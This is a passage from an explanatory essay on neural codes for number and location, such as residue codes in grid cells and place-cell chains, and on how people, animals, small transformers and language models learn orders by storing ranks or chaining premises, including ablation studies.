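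This mechanism resembles the neuron that adds. One operation works for many countries, which suggests that their vectors form an organised family, but the model doesn't have to compare the vector for a country with the vector for its capital. Williams gets to a structural representation only by extending the mechanism in a way he calls somewhat speculative. In his proposal, the model would calculate the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". Attention might bring the two vectors together, and a later step in the same layer might calculate the offset. Researchers could test this by altering the offset between "France" and "Paris", while keeping both vectors recognisable, and checking whether the answer for Poland shifts to match.

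## Neural codes for number and place

In Shea's adding circuit, each neuron represents a number by how fast it fires. Neurons can also represent a number by which of them are active. The code determines whether the activity for 2 is more like the activity for 3 than the activity for 6, and so how much of the numbers' order later processing has to supply. One can measure this similarity by listing the firing rates of a group of neurons for each number and calculating the distances between the lists, as with activation vectors in an artificial network.

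### Four codes and their distances

The simplest code for the numbers from 1 to N gives each number its own neuron, like the separate units for the four people, so any two lists are √2 apart. A second code uses a single neuron whose rate is proportional to the number, so the distance between i and j is |i − j|. A third code, like a thermometer, switches on the first n neurons for the number n. The lists for i and j then differ in |i − j| places and are √|i − j| apart.

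In the fourth code, each neuron has a preferred number but also responds, less strongly, to nearby ones. Its tuning curve, a graph of its response against number, is bell-shaped and overlaps with those of neighbouring neurons. The table uses a crude version for the numbers 1 to 6, in which the neuron that prefers a given number fires with strength 1 and the neurons on either side fire with strength ½. It includes two extra neurons, for 0 and 7, so that the neurons for 1 and 6 also have a neighbour on each side.

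| Code | Activity for 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per number | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Single firing rate | (2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First n neurons on | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Overlapping tuning | (0, ½, 1, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

If each number has its own neuron, a downstream reader needs a stored table to determine that 6 is more than 2. If one neuron's firing rate represents the number, the rate carries both the order of the numbers and the size of every gap between them. In a thermometer code, where larger numbers activate more neurons, the distances between activity patterns rank the gaps correctly but compress the large ones, because each extra neuron adds a step at right angles to all the earlier steps. A reader that counts the active neurons recovers the number without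 this distortion.

With overlapping tuning, 5 and 6 are equally far from 2, because neither shares an active neuron with it. The distances show which numbers are neighbours but not which of two distant numbers is further away. With wider tuning curves, the distances still level off, but at larger gaps between numbers. A reader could still work out that 6 is further from 2 than 5 is by counting through the neighbours from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on, but this takes more steps the further apart the numbers are.

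A linear probe can recover every number whether each neuron fires for only one number or also fires for neighboring numbers, but only the overlapping code helps with a number left out of training. The neuron that prefers 4 also fires for 3 and 5, so a probe trained without 4 has some basis for placing it.

Brains use more than one of these codes. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) give the example of the neurons that control horizontal gaze, which all fire faster as the eye turns further outwards. Head-direction neurons each fire when the animal's head points within a narrow range of angles. This is closer to the fourth code, bent into a circle.

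### A code made of remainders

A residue code represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed periods. With periods of 3, 4 and 5, seven is (1, 3, 2), because it leaves 1 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 4, and 2 when divided by 5. Eight is (2, 0, 3). No two of these periods share a factor greater than 1, so every number from 0 to 59 has a different set of remainders. At 60 the code starts again from (0, 0, 0).

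If each possible remainder has its own neuron, this code needs only 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 neurons for 60 numbers. With more and larger periods, the range grows much faster than the number of neurons. Fiete and colleagues give the example of periods 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, which distinguish 1,007,760 numbers and would take 80 neurons.

To add seven and eight, a reader adds each pair of remainders and starts again from zero on reaching the period. The sums are 3, 3 and 5, which become (0, 3, 0), the code for fifteen. The reader never has to carry from one component to another. Multiplying the remainders the same way gives (2, 0, 1), the code for 56.

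Deciding which number is larger is much harder. Fifteen is larger than seven, but none of its remainders is larger than the corresponding remainder of seven, and two are smaller. To compare the numbers, a reader can reconstruct each one by multiplying its three remainders by 40, 45 and 36, adding the results, and taking the remainder after division by 60. (Each multiplier leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by its own period and 0 when divided by the other two.) For fifteen, whose remainders are (0, 3, 0), the sum is 135, which leaves 15. The last step is difficult for a simple reader because a weighted sum can't take a remainder.

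Similarity between codes is also a poor guide to the distance between numbers. Compared with the code for 0, the code for 40, (1, 0, 0), differs in one component, while the code for 1, (1, 1, 1), differs in all three. The residue code is therefore explicit for sums but implicit for order. It also makes some facts easier to find than a single firing rate does. For example, a reader can tell that 7 is odd from its remainder of 3 on division by 4.

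The code can also be used to detect errors. If a system only needs the numbers from 0 to 11, the first two remainders identify each number and the third serves as a check. For example, the code for seven is (1, 3, 2). If an error changes the last remainder to 3, the result is (1, 3, 3), which is the code for 43 and so falls outside the range.

Fiete and colleagues rank residue codes alongside place-value numerals and above arbitrary names. Arbitrary names can distinguish just as many numbers, but every comparison or sum requires a lookup table. They also say Roman numerals have no simple rules for addition, but purely additive Roman numerals do.

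### Do grid cells use remainders?

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. As a rat explores an enclosure, a grid cell fires whenever the animal is near any corner of an imaginary lattice of equal triangles that covers the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are offset from one another. A group of such cells, called a module, encodes where the rat is within one repeating unit of the lattice, but not which unit it is in. On a straight track, this position is the remainder after dividing the rat's distance along the track by the length of the repeating unit.

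Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006), in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, proposed that several modules form a residue code for the rat's position. If three modules have periods of 30, 40 and 50 cm, a rat 70 cm along the track has the remainders (10, 30, 20). When it runs another 80 cm, each module updates its own remainder, giving (0, 30, 0), the remainders for 150 cm. This would suit path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its movements, because no module needs a carry from another.

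The proposal would also explain how grid cells with short periods can encode position over long distances. The periods measured by 2008 ran from about 30 to 70 cm, but wild rats forage over 100 m to 1 km. Fiete and colleagues calculated that twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 cm, each accurate to a fifth of its period, could specify a position along 2,000 m to within 6 cm. Encoding position in a square 2,000 m on each side would take about 50,000 grid cells, even with 1,000 cells active at a time in each module. Using a separate group of ten neurons for each 6 cm patch of the same square would take about 10 billion neurons, while a rat's hippocampus has roughly a million.

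These figures describe the code's potential capacity, which depends on how precise the remainders are. Lattices with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm don't all return exactly to their starting points at the same position within 23 m. But at 108 cm the remainders are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm, so a reader with a 1 cm margin of error would confuse that position with the start. The calculation also assumes that the lattices stay regular over areas far larger than the enclosures where experimenters had recorded them.

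In *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015) propose instead that the module with the largest period gives a rough position and the smaller ones refine it, somewhat as later digits of a number refine earlier ones. The code's range is then only the largest period. Their theory predicts that each period is 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, and they report that it explains the measured structure of grids in rodents. The twelve periods in Fiete and colleagues' calculation are much closer together, with ratios no higher than 1.14.

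That counts against this particular choice of periods more than against residue coding. Periods of 40, 60 and 90 cm, each 1.5 times the last, realign only after 360 cm, so in principle they can still distinguish positions well beyond 90 cm. The extra range matters only if something in the brain uses it. According to *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, researchers also disagree about whether the code's efficiency depends on precisely tuned periods.

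More recent work complicates both theories. *Robust variability of grid cell properties within individual grid modules enhances encoding* analyses recordings from three rats and finds that the cells in a single module vary enough for that module alone to encode local space, although several modules together encode it more accurately. *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* finds that grid cells can switch, within one session, between firing at fixed positions in a task and measuring distance independently of the environment. Without the position-based firing, animals could still find a reward marked by a cue, but that firing seemed to help when they had to rely on path integration. The study therefore argues against treating grid cells as the brain's general-purpose record of location.

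### Names for places, or distances between them?

Even if grid cells do form a residue code, other brain areas might not use its arithmetic. Fiete and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading the code, one of which is to treat each combination of remainders as an arbitrary label for a place. That would let a rat recognise a landmark whose appearance has changed, or tell apart two places that look the same. The label would be useful because path integration produced it by addition, even though brain areas reading it this way would ignore the arithmetic.

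To run straight home after a long, winding search, a rat needs a direction and perhaps a distance. Over short distances the grid code already provides this, because small movements produce small changes in every module. *Hexagons all the way down* uses a model to show that a module of as few as seven idealised cells can preserve distances locally. Over long distances, differences in the code no longer match differences in position. With periods of 17, 18 and 19, positions 16 and 5,813 have the remainders (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18), which are close together although the positions are nearly as far apart as the code allows.

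Fiete and colleagues show that a single layer of neurons can't convert such remainders into long distances. An additional network with feedback can, but in 2008 nobody knew whether rats had one. Rats can home accurately in enclosures about 2 m across, but they might not need such a network over those distances. If a rat could head straight home without landmarks from much further away than its largest grid period, that would suggest that its brain decodes the remainders.

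### Chains of place cells

Place cells in the hippocampus each typically fire when an animal is in a particular region of its surroundings. Different cells' regions overlap, so place cells resemble the fourth code in the table, but they represent places instead of numbers. Nearby places share active cells, but any two places that share none are equally different in this code, however far apart they are.

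The positions of place cells in the brain don't encode the distances between the places they represent. Two neighboring cells may fire at opposite ends of a room. The set of active cells also changes unpredictably from one environment to another, so no fixed arrangement of cells could map every environment.

But the order in which place cells activate one another can carry the layout of a room. When a rat is still, its place cells can fire in chains that correspond to possible routes. Suppose one chain from the nest to some food contains five cells and another contains eight, and the cells stand for places about equally far apart. By picking the shorter chain, the brain picks the shorter route. The same strategy of moving from neighbour to neighbour recovers the order of distant items from overlapping tuning, but here the cells carry it out themselves by activating one another.

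Shea argues that these chains are plausibly a structural representation, in which a relation between vehicles itself has content. Each cell stands for a location because its activity correlates with that location when the animal moves around. When one cell activates another during planning, the activation represents that the two locations are near each other. It has this content because the choice of route depends on it, and the choice works because cells that activate each other stand for nearby places. Shea's claim is about the activation of one cell by another, not the standing connections that make it possible.

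Shea's case depends on how the brain plans routes. Comparing the lengths of chains is one of many proposals, and he notes that others work in parallel across the whole set of cells. Those might use the same relation, but each would have to pass the test separately. It is also uncertain what the chain represents. Two places on either side of a wall may be a few centimetres apart but a long walk from each other. If place cells come to activate each other because the rat has gone from one place to the next, a link between them would represent a possible step rather than nearness. The chain would still be a structural representation, though more like the Underground map than a street plan.

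### Numerals and dots in the brain

Monkeys have neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number of items, and similar units have appeared in artificial networks that were not trained on number. If such neurons also respond to nearby numbers, they form a code like the fourth code. People also use numerals, whose shapes don't show their order. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the brain gives the numeral 6 the same place in the same code as six dots.

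Lyons, Ansari and Beilock (2014), in *Qualitatively different coding of symbolic and nonsymbolic numbers in the human brain*, compared brain scans of people processing dot arrays and numerals. They looked at the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top of the brain, and correlated patterns of activity across voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain. With dots, the patterns for two numbers were more alike when their tuning curves were expected to overlap more. With numerals, all pairs had similar, modest correlations, as in a code with one neuron per number. The patterns for the numeral 6 and for six dots were also no more alike than expected if the two had separate codes.

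Yet total activity in the same region followed the logarithm of the number for both formats. The two results are compatible because a correlation between patterns ignores their overall level. For numerals, the pattern of activity could therefore identify each number while the total activity puts the numbers in order, although these scans don't show whether any other part of the brain uses the total.

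Other results point to separate codes. In *Symbols Are Special*, Sokolowski, Hawes and colleagues (2021) scanned 45 adults using adaptation, in which the brain's response weakens when a stimulus repeats and recovers when something relevant changes. The regions and patterns associated with numerals were largely distinct from those for quantities and physical size. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers* describes single-neuron recordings from surgical patients that also found different neurons for numerals and for dots. *Trajectories of Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Magnitude Processing in the First Year* reports that adults are worse at comparing a numeral with a dot array than at comparing two dot arrays. Mixing numerals with number words doesn't impair performance in this way, so the problem isn't simply that the two items look different.

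*The Symbol Grounding Problem Revisited* describes an adaptation study in which people saw many numbers of similar size and then a different one. The response in the intraparietal sulcus stayed low when the new number was close to the earlier ones, even if the format had changed between dots and numerals, which a code shared by both formats would explain.

The flat correlations for numerals are weaker evidence than they may seem. A voxel averages the activity of a vast number of neurons, so a scan can detect overlapping tuning only if neurons with similar preferences cluster together. If neurons that prefer different numerals are thoroughly mixed, the voxel patterns could look flat even if the neurons' tuning overlaps a great deal. The separate neurons in surgical patients are stronger evidence, though separate neurons could still have the same similarity structure.

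Training may also matter. In *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*, Strock, Liu and colleagues trained an artificial network modelled on the visual pathway to compare dot arrays of one to nine dots. To link dots to handwritten numerals, they then trained one version of the network to judge whether a numeral or a dot array represented the larger number. They trained another to give matching numerals and dot arrays the same label, such as "seven" for both the numeral 7 and seven dots, while continuing its training on dot comparison.

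When the researchers tested the networks on pairs of numerals, which neither version had been trained on, the first version was right 82 per cent of the time and the second 59 per cent, where chance was 50. The positions of numerals and dots along the main number dimension correlated at 0.94 in the first version and 0.47 in the second. This fits the idea that shared structure helps a network generalise, but the two kinds of training also differed in another way. To compare numerals with dots, a network has to learn roughly where each numeral ranks, whereas to label numerals it only has to tell them apart. The first version's higher score could come from learning those ranks, with the alignment as a by-product.

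Further training on numerals alone preserved the order but made the representations of numerals and dots less similar, and accuracy with dots fell from above 94 per cent to about 75 per cent. Strock and colleagues relate this to imaging evidence that the codes for numerals and quantities are similar in early childhood and diverge with experience. If that is right, some of the evidence for separate codes in adults may reflect years of practice.

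### Rewards on a number line

A neural code can carry an order that isn't in the stimuli. In *Neural structure mapping in human probabilistic reward learning*, Luyckx, Nili and colleagues (2019) recorded EEG from 46 people during two tasks. In one, they saw streams of ten digits from 1 to 6, some blue and some orange, and judged which colour had the higher average (or, for 24 of them, the lower). In the other, they learned by trial and error how often each of six coloured donkeys paid a reward. The probabilities ran from 5 to 95 per cent in equal steps, and nothing linked the donkeys to numbers.

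From about a tenth of a second after a digit appeared, the activity for 3 was more like the activity for 4 than for 5. Donkeys with similar payouts also produced similar activity. When the researchers compared the two tasks directly, they found that between about 350 and 600 milliseconds, the activity for the best donkey was most like that for 6, the activity for the worst was most like that for 1, and the others tended to match in order. The effect held when they left out any one digit and its matching donkey, and when they left out all the exact matches and tested only whether similarity declined with distance.

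A signal near the top of the head grew with both larger numbers and better donkeys, but the match between numbers and donkeys remained after the researchers removed that signal statistically. The match was clearly weaker when they reduced the data to a single dimension. Both results suggest that a bigger overall response does not fully explain the match. A second dimension roughly separated the extremes, such as 1 and 6, from the middle, which may reflect how certain people were about their choices.

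Luyckx and colleagues suggest that people reuse their sense of number to organise new values. Their evidence is that choices in the number task helped to predict the neural patterns for the donkeys, while choices between donkeys didn't help to predict the patterns for numbers. A finer test didn't support the suggestion. People who gave extra weight to large numbers in their judgements also had neural codes that spread large numbers further apart, with a correlation of 0.57, but their judgements didn't predict how far apart their codes spread the better donkeys. Numbers and rewards might instead share a general code for "more" that isn't specific to either.

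A shared code could make learning faster. In a simulation, Luyckx and colleagues trained a simple network on six inputs and then on six new ones. It learned the second set faster if both sets had the same similarity structure, provided the researchers kept the connections from the hidden layer to the output intact. Those connections read out the hidden layer, so the network reused a way of reading the structure as well as the structure itself. All the human participants already knew numbers, so the experiment couldn't test whether this knowledge helped them learn about the donkeys.

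### Does the brain read its own maps?

Like the primary visual cortex, some other parts of the cortex have an orderly layout. In numerosity maps, for example, the number that evokes the strongest response changes gradually across the cortical surface. Researchers can read such a layout as a map using a scanner, but this doesn't show that the brain also reads it that way.

Artiga's test for the visual cortex also applies to number. If the neurons in a numerosity map swapped places but kept their inputs and outputs, and people could still compare quantities just as well, then the connections and firing would carry the order, and the physical layout would only save wiring. Neurons with similar preferences often need to exchange signals, and placing them close together keeps their connections short, which saves space and energy.

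The physical distance between neurons could matter in some cases, because signals take longer to travel along longer fibres and some chemicals affect all the neurons near where they are released. A layout might also help the right connections form as the brain grows. It would then partly explain why the brain has a good code for number, even if nothing in the adult brain responded to the layout.

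Anatomical layout plays only a limited role in grid cells. The spacing of their firing fields increases in steps from the top to the bottom of the entorhinal cortex, as *Coordinating Cognition* describes, so a cell's location in the cortex indicates its scale. But within a module, cells with similar lattice positions don't appear to cluster together. The rest of the brain therefore has to get any information about the rat's location from which of these cells are firing rather than from where the cells are.

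## Learning an order: storing ranks or reasoning through the premises

Someone who hears the three sentences about the heights of Ben, Ada, Dov and Cleo can say that Ben is taller than Cleo, although no sentence compares them. They might have ranked the four people by height while listening, or they might have remembered the sentences and chained them together when asked. Psychologists call this task transitive inference. Because the premises are the same either way, the task clearly shows how a learner can encode a relation explicitly or leave it to be worked out later.

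*Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes the standard version. A learner sees pairs of pictures from a hidden list of seven, A to G, and gets a reward for choosing the one that comes earlier in the list. Training uses only the six pairs of neighbours, such as AB and BC. The test uses all 21 pairs, and a learner that had only memorised the training pairs would have to guess on the 15 new ones. A is always the correct choice in training and G never is, which makes pairs that include them easier. Each of the other five pictures is correct against one neighbour and incorrect against the other, so counting how often each was correct doesn't help with a pair such as BD.

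The number of test pairs grows with the square of the number of premises, according to *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*. With 50 items, there are 49 pairs to teach and 1,176 to infer. Many animals can infer pairs they were not taught. According to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, the first animal study found that squirrel monkeys did about as well as four-year-old children on a list of five items, and transitive inference has since been reported in at least 20 species.

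### What stored ranks should look like

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, derives the arrangement that a neural network should prefer if it stores ranks. Suppose item i has the vector hᵢ, and the network reads it along a fixed direction w of length 1. The item's score is sᵢ = w · hᵢ, and the network puts j above i when sⱼ is greater than sᵢ. Training on neighbours requires each score to exceed the one below it by at least some minimum gap γ:

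sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Many sets of vectors meet this condition. Singh assumes that the network settles on the set with the smallest total squared length, because of weight decay, a common training method that shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. The rest follows from these assumptions:

1. Only the part of a vector that lies along w affects its score. Any other part adds length without improving the answers, so the smallest vectors all lie on one line.
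2. Every gap is positive, so the scores rise with rank, and the network answers correctly for every pair, including those it never saw in training.
3. The line is centred on zero, because moving all the scores in one direction would add length.
4. For N scores centred on zero, the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs, divided by N. Items k ranks apart must differ by at least kγ. All these differences are as small as possible only when every gap is exactly γ, so the items are evenly spaced.

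Four items would therefore have scores of −1.5γ, −0.5γ, 0.5γ and 1.5γ.

Like the paper bars, scores on a line can't form a circle, so learning how neighbours compare is enough to determine the order of every other pair. But Singh assumes from the start that the network gives each item a score and compares the scores. A network that memorised each pair separately would also fit the training data, so the derivation explains what shape the scores should take but not why a network would use them.

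However, networks can learn to use them. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* examines networks that had learned how to learn new orders from pairs. In these networks, the alignment of each item's vector with the output weights encoded the item's rank, and a pair was represented by subtracting one item's vector from the other's. Subtraction of this kind makes Shea's boundary between organised and structural representations hard to draw.

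Singh also claims that the line should stretch at its ends, because an end item has to be kept apart from only one neighbour. This doesn't follow from the derivation, because any gap wider than γ increases the total squared length without any benefit, however many neighbours an item has. But the line that Singh found in a trained network did stretch at the ends, so some other explanation is needed.

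One possible explanation is the way the network was trained. Singh used cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. This penalty keeps falling as gaps widen, though by less and less, rather than requiring a fixed minimum gap. Widening the middle gap pushes half the items up and half down, while widening an end gap mainly moves one item, so end gaps can widen with less total change in the scores. If the probability follows the usual logistic curve and training adds a second penalty of 0.058 times the sum of the squared scores, four items end up with a middle gap of 1.00 and end gaps of about 1.32.

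### Opposite patterns of error

If people store ranks, pairs further apart in the order should be easier to judge, whereas if they chain premises, those pairs should be harder. Suppose each stored score varies independently, following a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the gap between neighbours. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 gaps, and the chance of a correct answer for items d ranks apart is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above the mean. For chaining, if each premise independently has a 95 per cent chance of being used correctly and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95 to the power d.

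| Ranks apart | Stored ranks | Chained premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

The assumed amount of noise changes the exact figures, but stored ranks still produce the symbolic distance effect and chaining still produces the reverse.

*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* makes the same contrast and reports that animals generally become more accurate as the items get further apart in the order. In *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys learning lists of nine pictures were almost perfect on pairs such as AG and BH after one session, but still made many errors on neighbouring pictures. They were also faster on distant pairs. Chaining has difficulty explaining this pattern, because a conclusion that depends on several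 uncertain premises should be less reliable than any one of them.

The symbolic distance effect is stronger evidence against chaining than a reverse distance effect is for it. *A Neurocomputational Approach to Trained and Transitive Relations in Equivalence Classes* describes experiments in which people learn that A goes with B, B with C and so on, with no order involved. They are slower and less accurate on pairs they have to infer, and items seem less closely related the more links separate them. One explanation is that associations weaken with each link, which would produce a reverse distance effect without step-by-step reasoning.

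### Small networks trained only on neighbours

To test the derivation, Singh trained small single-layer transformers, the kind of attention-based network used in language models, on hidden orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. With 15 items, the training set had 28 examples, made up of every neighbouring pair shown both ways round. The test set had 182 examples, made up of all the other pairs, also shown both ways round.

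The networks learned the training pairs almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs improved later, as the items' vectors moved closer to a single line. At the peak for 15 items, position along the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with rank. The difference between the network's outputs for the right and wrong answers, which is Singh's measure of confidence, was also larger for items that were further apart, even once accuracy could go no higher. Once items lie in order on a line, those with more ranks between them are bound to be further apart, so the ordering alone would produce the growing separation that Singh also presents as a distance effect.

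The vectors formed a line only with weight decay, as the derivation predicts, but as training continued, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated. Singh acknowledges that the derivation doesn't cover this. It describes the arrangement that weight decay favours but doesn't explain why a network would leave it. Singh also reports all the results from the point in training when accuracy on distant pairs was highest. This shows each network at its best, and choosing that point requires knowing the answers to the test.

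Singh then looked for similar lines in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits, the months and a set of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits matched best, with a correlation of about 0.81 between rank and the second principal component, and the months matched worst, at 0.41. Months run in a cycle, so a straight line is a poor fit for them. The size words came in between, although Singh's summary puts them ahead of the digits. The directions that encoded rank in the three sets were nearly at right angles to one another, so the model doesn't seem to have one general direction for "more".

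This part of the study is only loosely connected to transitive inference. Singh neither asked the language model to compare anything nor changed its activations to see whether its answers would change. The model's training text also contained these sequences in full, so the model could learn them without inferring them from neighbouring pairs.

### Orders in the human brain

Patterns of brain activity can also form a line after people learn an order from neighbouring pairs. In one brain-imaging experiment, 34 people learned the order of two separate sets of six unfamiliar objects from neighbouring pairs within each set. In a scanner, they later compared objects from the same set correctly about 86 per cent of the time when the objects were neighbours and 97 per cent when they were further apart, and they were faster on the more distant pairs. In parts of the parietal and frontal cortex, activity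 patterns for each set lay along a curved line in order of rank. The two lines overlapped, so the top object in one set produced activity much like that for the top object in the other. The patterns for neighbouring objects tended to be further apart at the ends of a line than in the middle.

The participants then had 20 trials with one new pair, which taught them that the lowest object in one set ranked above the highest object in the other. Someone who had stored the premises as sentences would need only this fact to join the two lists. Someone who had stored each object's rank within its own set would have to change the ranks of at least one whole set.

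Many participants managed this. Brain activity shifted towards representing all twelve objects on a single line, and it shifted more in participants whose answers showed that they had joined the lists. But a sizeable group learned the new pair as an exception and otherwise kept answering as if the two sets had parallel ranks. An artificial network with ordinary training also learned the pair as an exception, even after much longer training on it. Stored ranks make comparisons easy, but a single new fact can require changing many of them.

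### Two strategies in one learner

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and neural networks use both a geometric strategy, storing ranks, and an algebraic strategy, chaining premises. They note that researchers have usually associated neural networks with the geometric strategy, and cite Lippl and colleagues (2024) and Noroozizadeh and colleagues (2026) among other examples.

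Their argument is about how much work each strategy takes. The geometric strategy, storing ranks, requires work in advance for every new order, but then each question takes only one comparison. The algebraic strategy, chaining premises, requires no preparation, but each question takes more steps the further apart the items are. Suppose learning an order takes 160 units of work, each comparison or step takes one unit, and a learner faces 500 questions about items that are 3.5 ranks apart on average. Chaining takes 1,750 units however many orders there are. Storing ranks takes 660 units if all the questions are about one order and 2,100 if they are spread over ten. A learner should therefore store ranks for orders that keep coming up and chain premises for new ones.

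If so, the same learner should show the symbolic distance effect for familiar orders and the reverse effect for new ones. In Russin and colleagues' model of chaining, the learner starts from one of the two items and follows the premises in a random direction until it reaches the other item or the end of the list. Reaching the end also gives the answer, because the other item must then lie in the other direction. In a list of nine, the search takes an average of 2.5 steps for items two ranks apart and 3.5 for items six ranks apart. Each step is reliable, but the learner can take only between one and five steps and guesses if it runs out. Under these assumptions, accuracy falls from 85 per cent at distance two to 75 per cent at distance six.

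### People comparing pictures and animals

In the first of two experiments, 40 people learned the order in which a group of aliens preferred seven pictured objects. They had 100 trials with feedback, each on a pair of neighbours in the order. In one later test, they answered questions about these objects from memory, with no useful clues on the screen. In another, they answered questions about new objects and were shown all the premises needed to work out the answers.

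Overall accuracy was similar, at about 77 per cent in the memory test and 78 per cent with new objects. But each additional rank between two items raised the odds of a correct answer by about a third in the memory test and lowered them by about a third with new objects. With new objects, response times rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair. In the memory test, they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds and didn't depend reliably on distance.

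Individual results varied a good deal. Only 22 of the 40 participants became more accurate with distance in the memory test and less accurate with distance on new objects. Response times for new objects were much more consistent, rising with distance for 39 participants. In the memory test, participants did better on neighbours than on items two ranks apart, which suggests that they had also memorised some of the training pairs. They were more accurate on distant pairs in that test but not reliably faster, whereas studies of the symbolic distance effect usually find faster responses to distant pairs.

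In the second experiment, participants were given eight statements that ranked nine animals by weight, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", and were asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The statements were true for 49 participants, while the other 50 saw statements based on a shuffled order that changed with every question. As the distance between the two animals in the ranking increased, accuracy rose with true statements and fell with shuffled ones. The median response time was 1.9 seconds with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones, so many participants who saw true statements probably answered from what they already knew.

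Prior knowledge still affected people who had to use shuffled statements. For animals two or more ranks apart, they were right 83 to 87 per cent of the time when the answer was true in the real world, but only 56 to 61 per cent when it was false.

More people dropped out of the shuffled version than the version with true statements, and Russin and colleagues excluded 17 people from the shuffled version for answering at chance but only one from the other. This could have biased the comparison, but the opposite effects of distance remained when they put the excluded participants back in.

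### The same tests on networks

Russin and colleagues also trained small transformers on many orders, teaching them to write out the relevant premises before answering. They then trained each network further on adjacent pairs from one fixed order of seven items. The networks showed the symbolic distance effect on this order and the reverse effect on new orders given in the prompt, where distant pairs also needed more written steps. These networks learned a usable order without weight decay, although it seemed essential in Singh's much smaller ones.

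The reverse effect in these networks comes partly from how Russin and colleagues taught them to reason. In three of the four formats they tried for the written steps, distant pairs needed more steps than close ones. In the fourth, they taught the networks to write each conclusion reached so far, such as "A is above C", instead of copying premises, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps.

The language models had no special training for this task, so they are a better test of whether the pattern arises by itself. Russin and colleagues asked 22 openly available models about real quantities, such as the populations of countries, and about the heights of people named in a list of premises. They excluded four models from the main comparison because these did no better than chance on the real quantities. As the distance between items grew, 15 of the remaining 18 models became more accurate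 on the real quantities and less accurate on the names.

But the models gave these answers immediately, without writing any reasoning, so the reverse effect doesn't show that they were chaining premises step by step. One explanation that Russin and colleagues suggest is that the models couldn't chain enough premises in a single pass through their layers. Evidence of chaining comes from a separate test, in which the models wrote out their reasoning up to various length limits. Distant pairs needed more text than close ones in 18 of the 19 models for which the researchers could estimate this.

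For real quantities, the symbolic distance effect in one of the models, Qwen3-32B, was partly built into the choice of items. Russin and colleagues chose the items after a trial run with that model, so that its accuracy would be close to chance for neighbours and close to perfect for items six ranks apart. In the other models, the effect could come from stored ranks or from text that directly compares the countries, since writers may be more likely to mention that Brazil has more people than Panama than to compare two countries of similar size.

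When the premises contradicted what the models had learned, both sources of information affected the answers. For example, some prompts reversed the order of American states by population, putting New Mexico at the top and California at the bottom. The instructions were to rely only on the comparisons given. Even so, in 81 of 110 combinations of model and quantity, immediate answers were more accurate when the premises matched the real order than when they reversed it. In 98 of the 110 combinations, accuracy on reversed premises rose with the amount of written reasoning.

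However, written reasoning sometimes mixes the two sources. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct joined two chains of reversed premises with the claim that Texas has more people than Kansas, which is true but was not in the prompt.

### Interfering with each strategy

Distance effects are indirect evidence, so Russin and colleagues also interfered with the networks' calculations. They looked for a double dissociation, in which two kinds of damage each impair a different ability and spare the other. They targeted stored ranks by finding the direction in the activation vectors that best matched the familiar order and removing each item's position along it at every layer. They targeted chaining by ablating the attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises during written reasoning.

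In the small transformers, erasing the rank direction made immediate answers about familiar items much less accurate but left answers given after written reasoning largely intact. Ablating two of the 32 heads had the opposite effect. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern when the researchers ablated 32 of its 4,096 heads. Erasing a random direction or ablating random heads generally had little effect.

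This is the strongest evidence in the study that the strategies depend on different parts of the network. It also shows that networks use the rank direction in some way, which Singh's correlations can't show. But it doesn't fully establish that the language model reads ranks from a line. When Russin and colleagues reversed every item's position along the rank direction, the small networks gave reversed answers, as they should if the direction works like a scale. Qwen3-32B became less accurate, but its answers didn't reverse. Writing a different order along the direction shifted its answers only slightly. The model may store the order in other places too, so that changing one copy puts it in conflict with the others, or it may use the direction for something more complicated than comparing scores.

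The strategies may also compete during learning. Russin and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, did better on new pairs in a transitive inference task than people who had not taken it. Each group had only 11 people. The researchers tried something similar by disabling the two premise-reading heads in small transformers while the networks learned a fixed order. The networks did better on distant pairs from that order and worse on new orders. The researchers chose the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks, but six of the other seven also showed the improvement on distant pairs.

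### How training affects the choice

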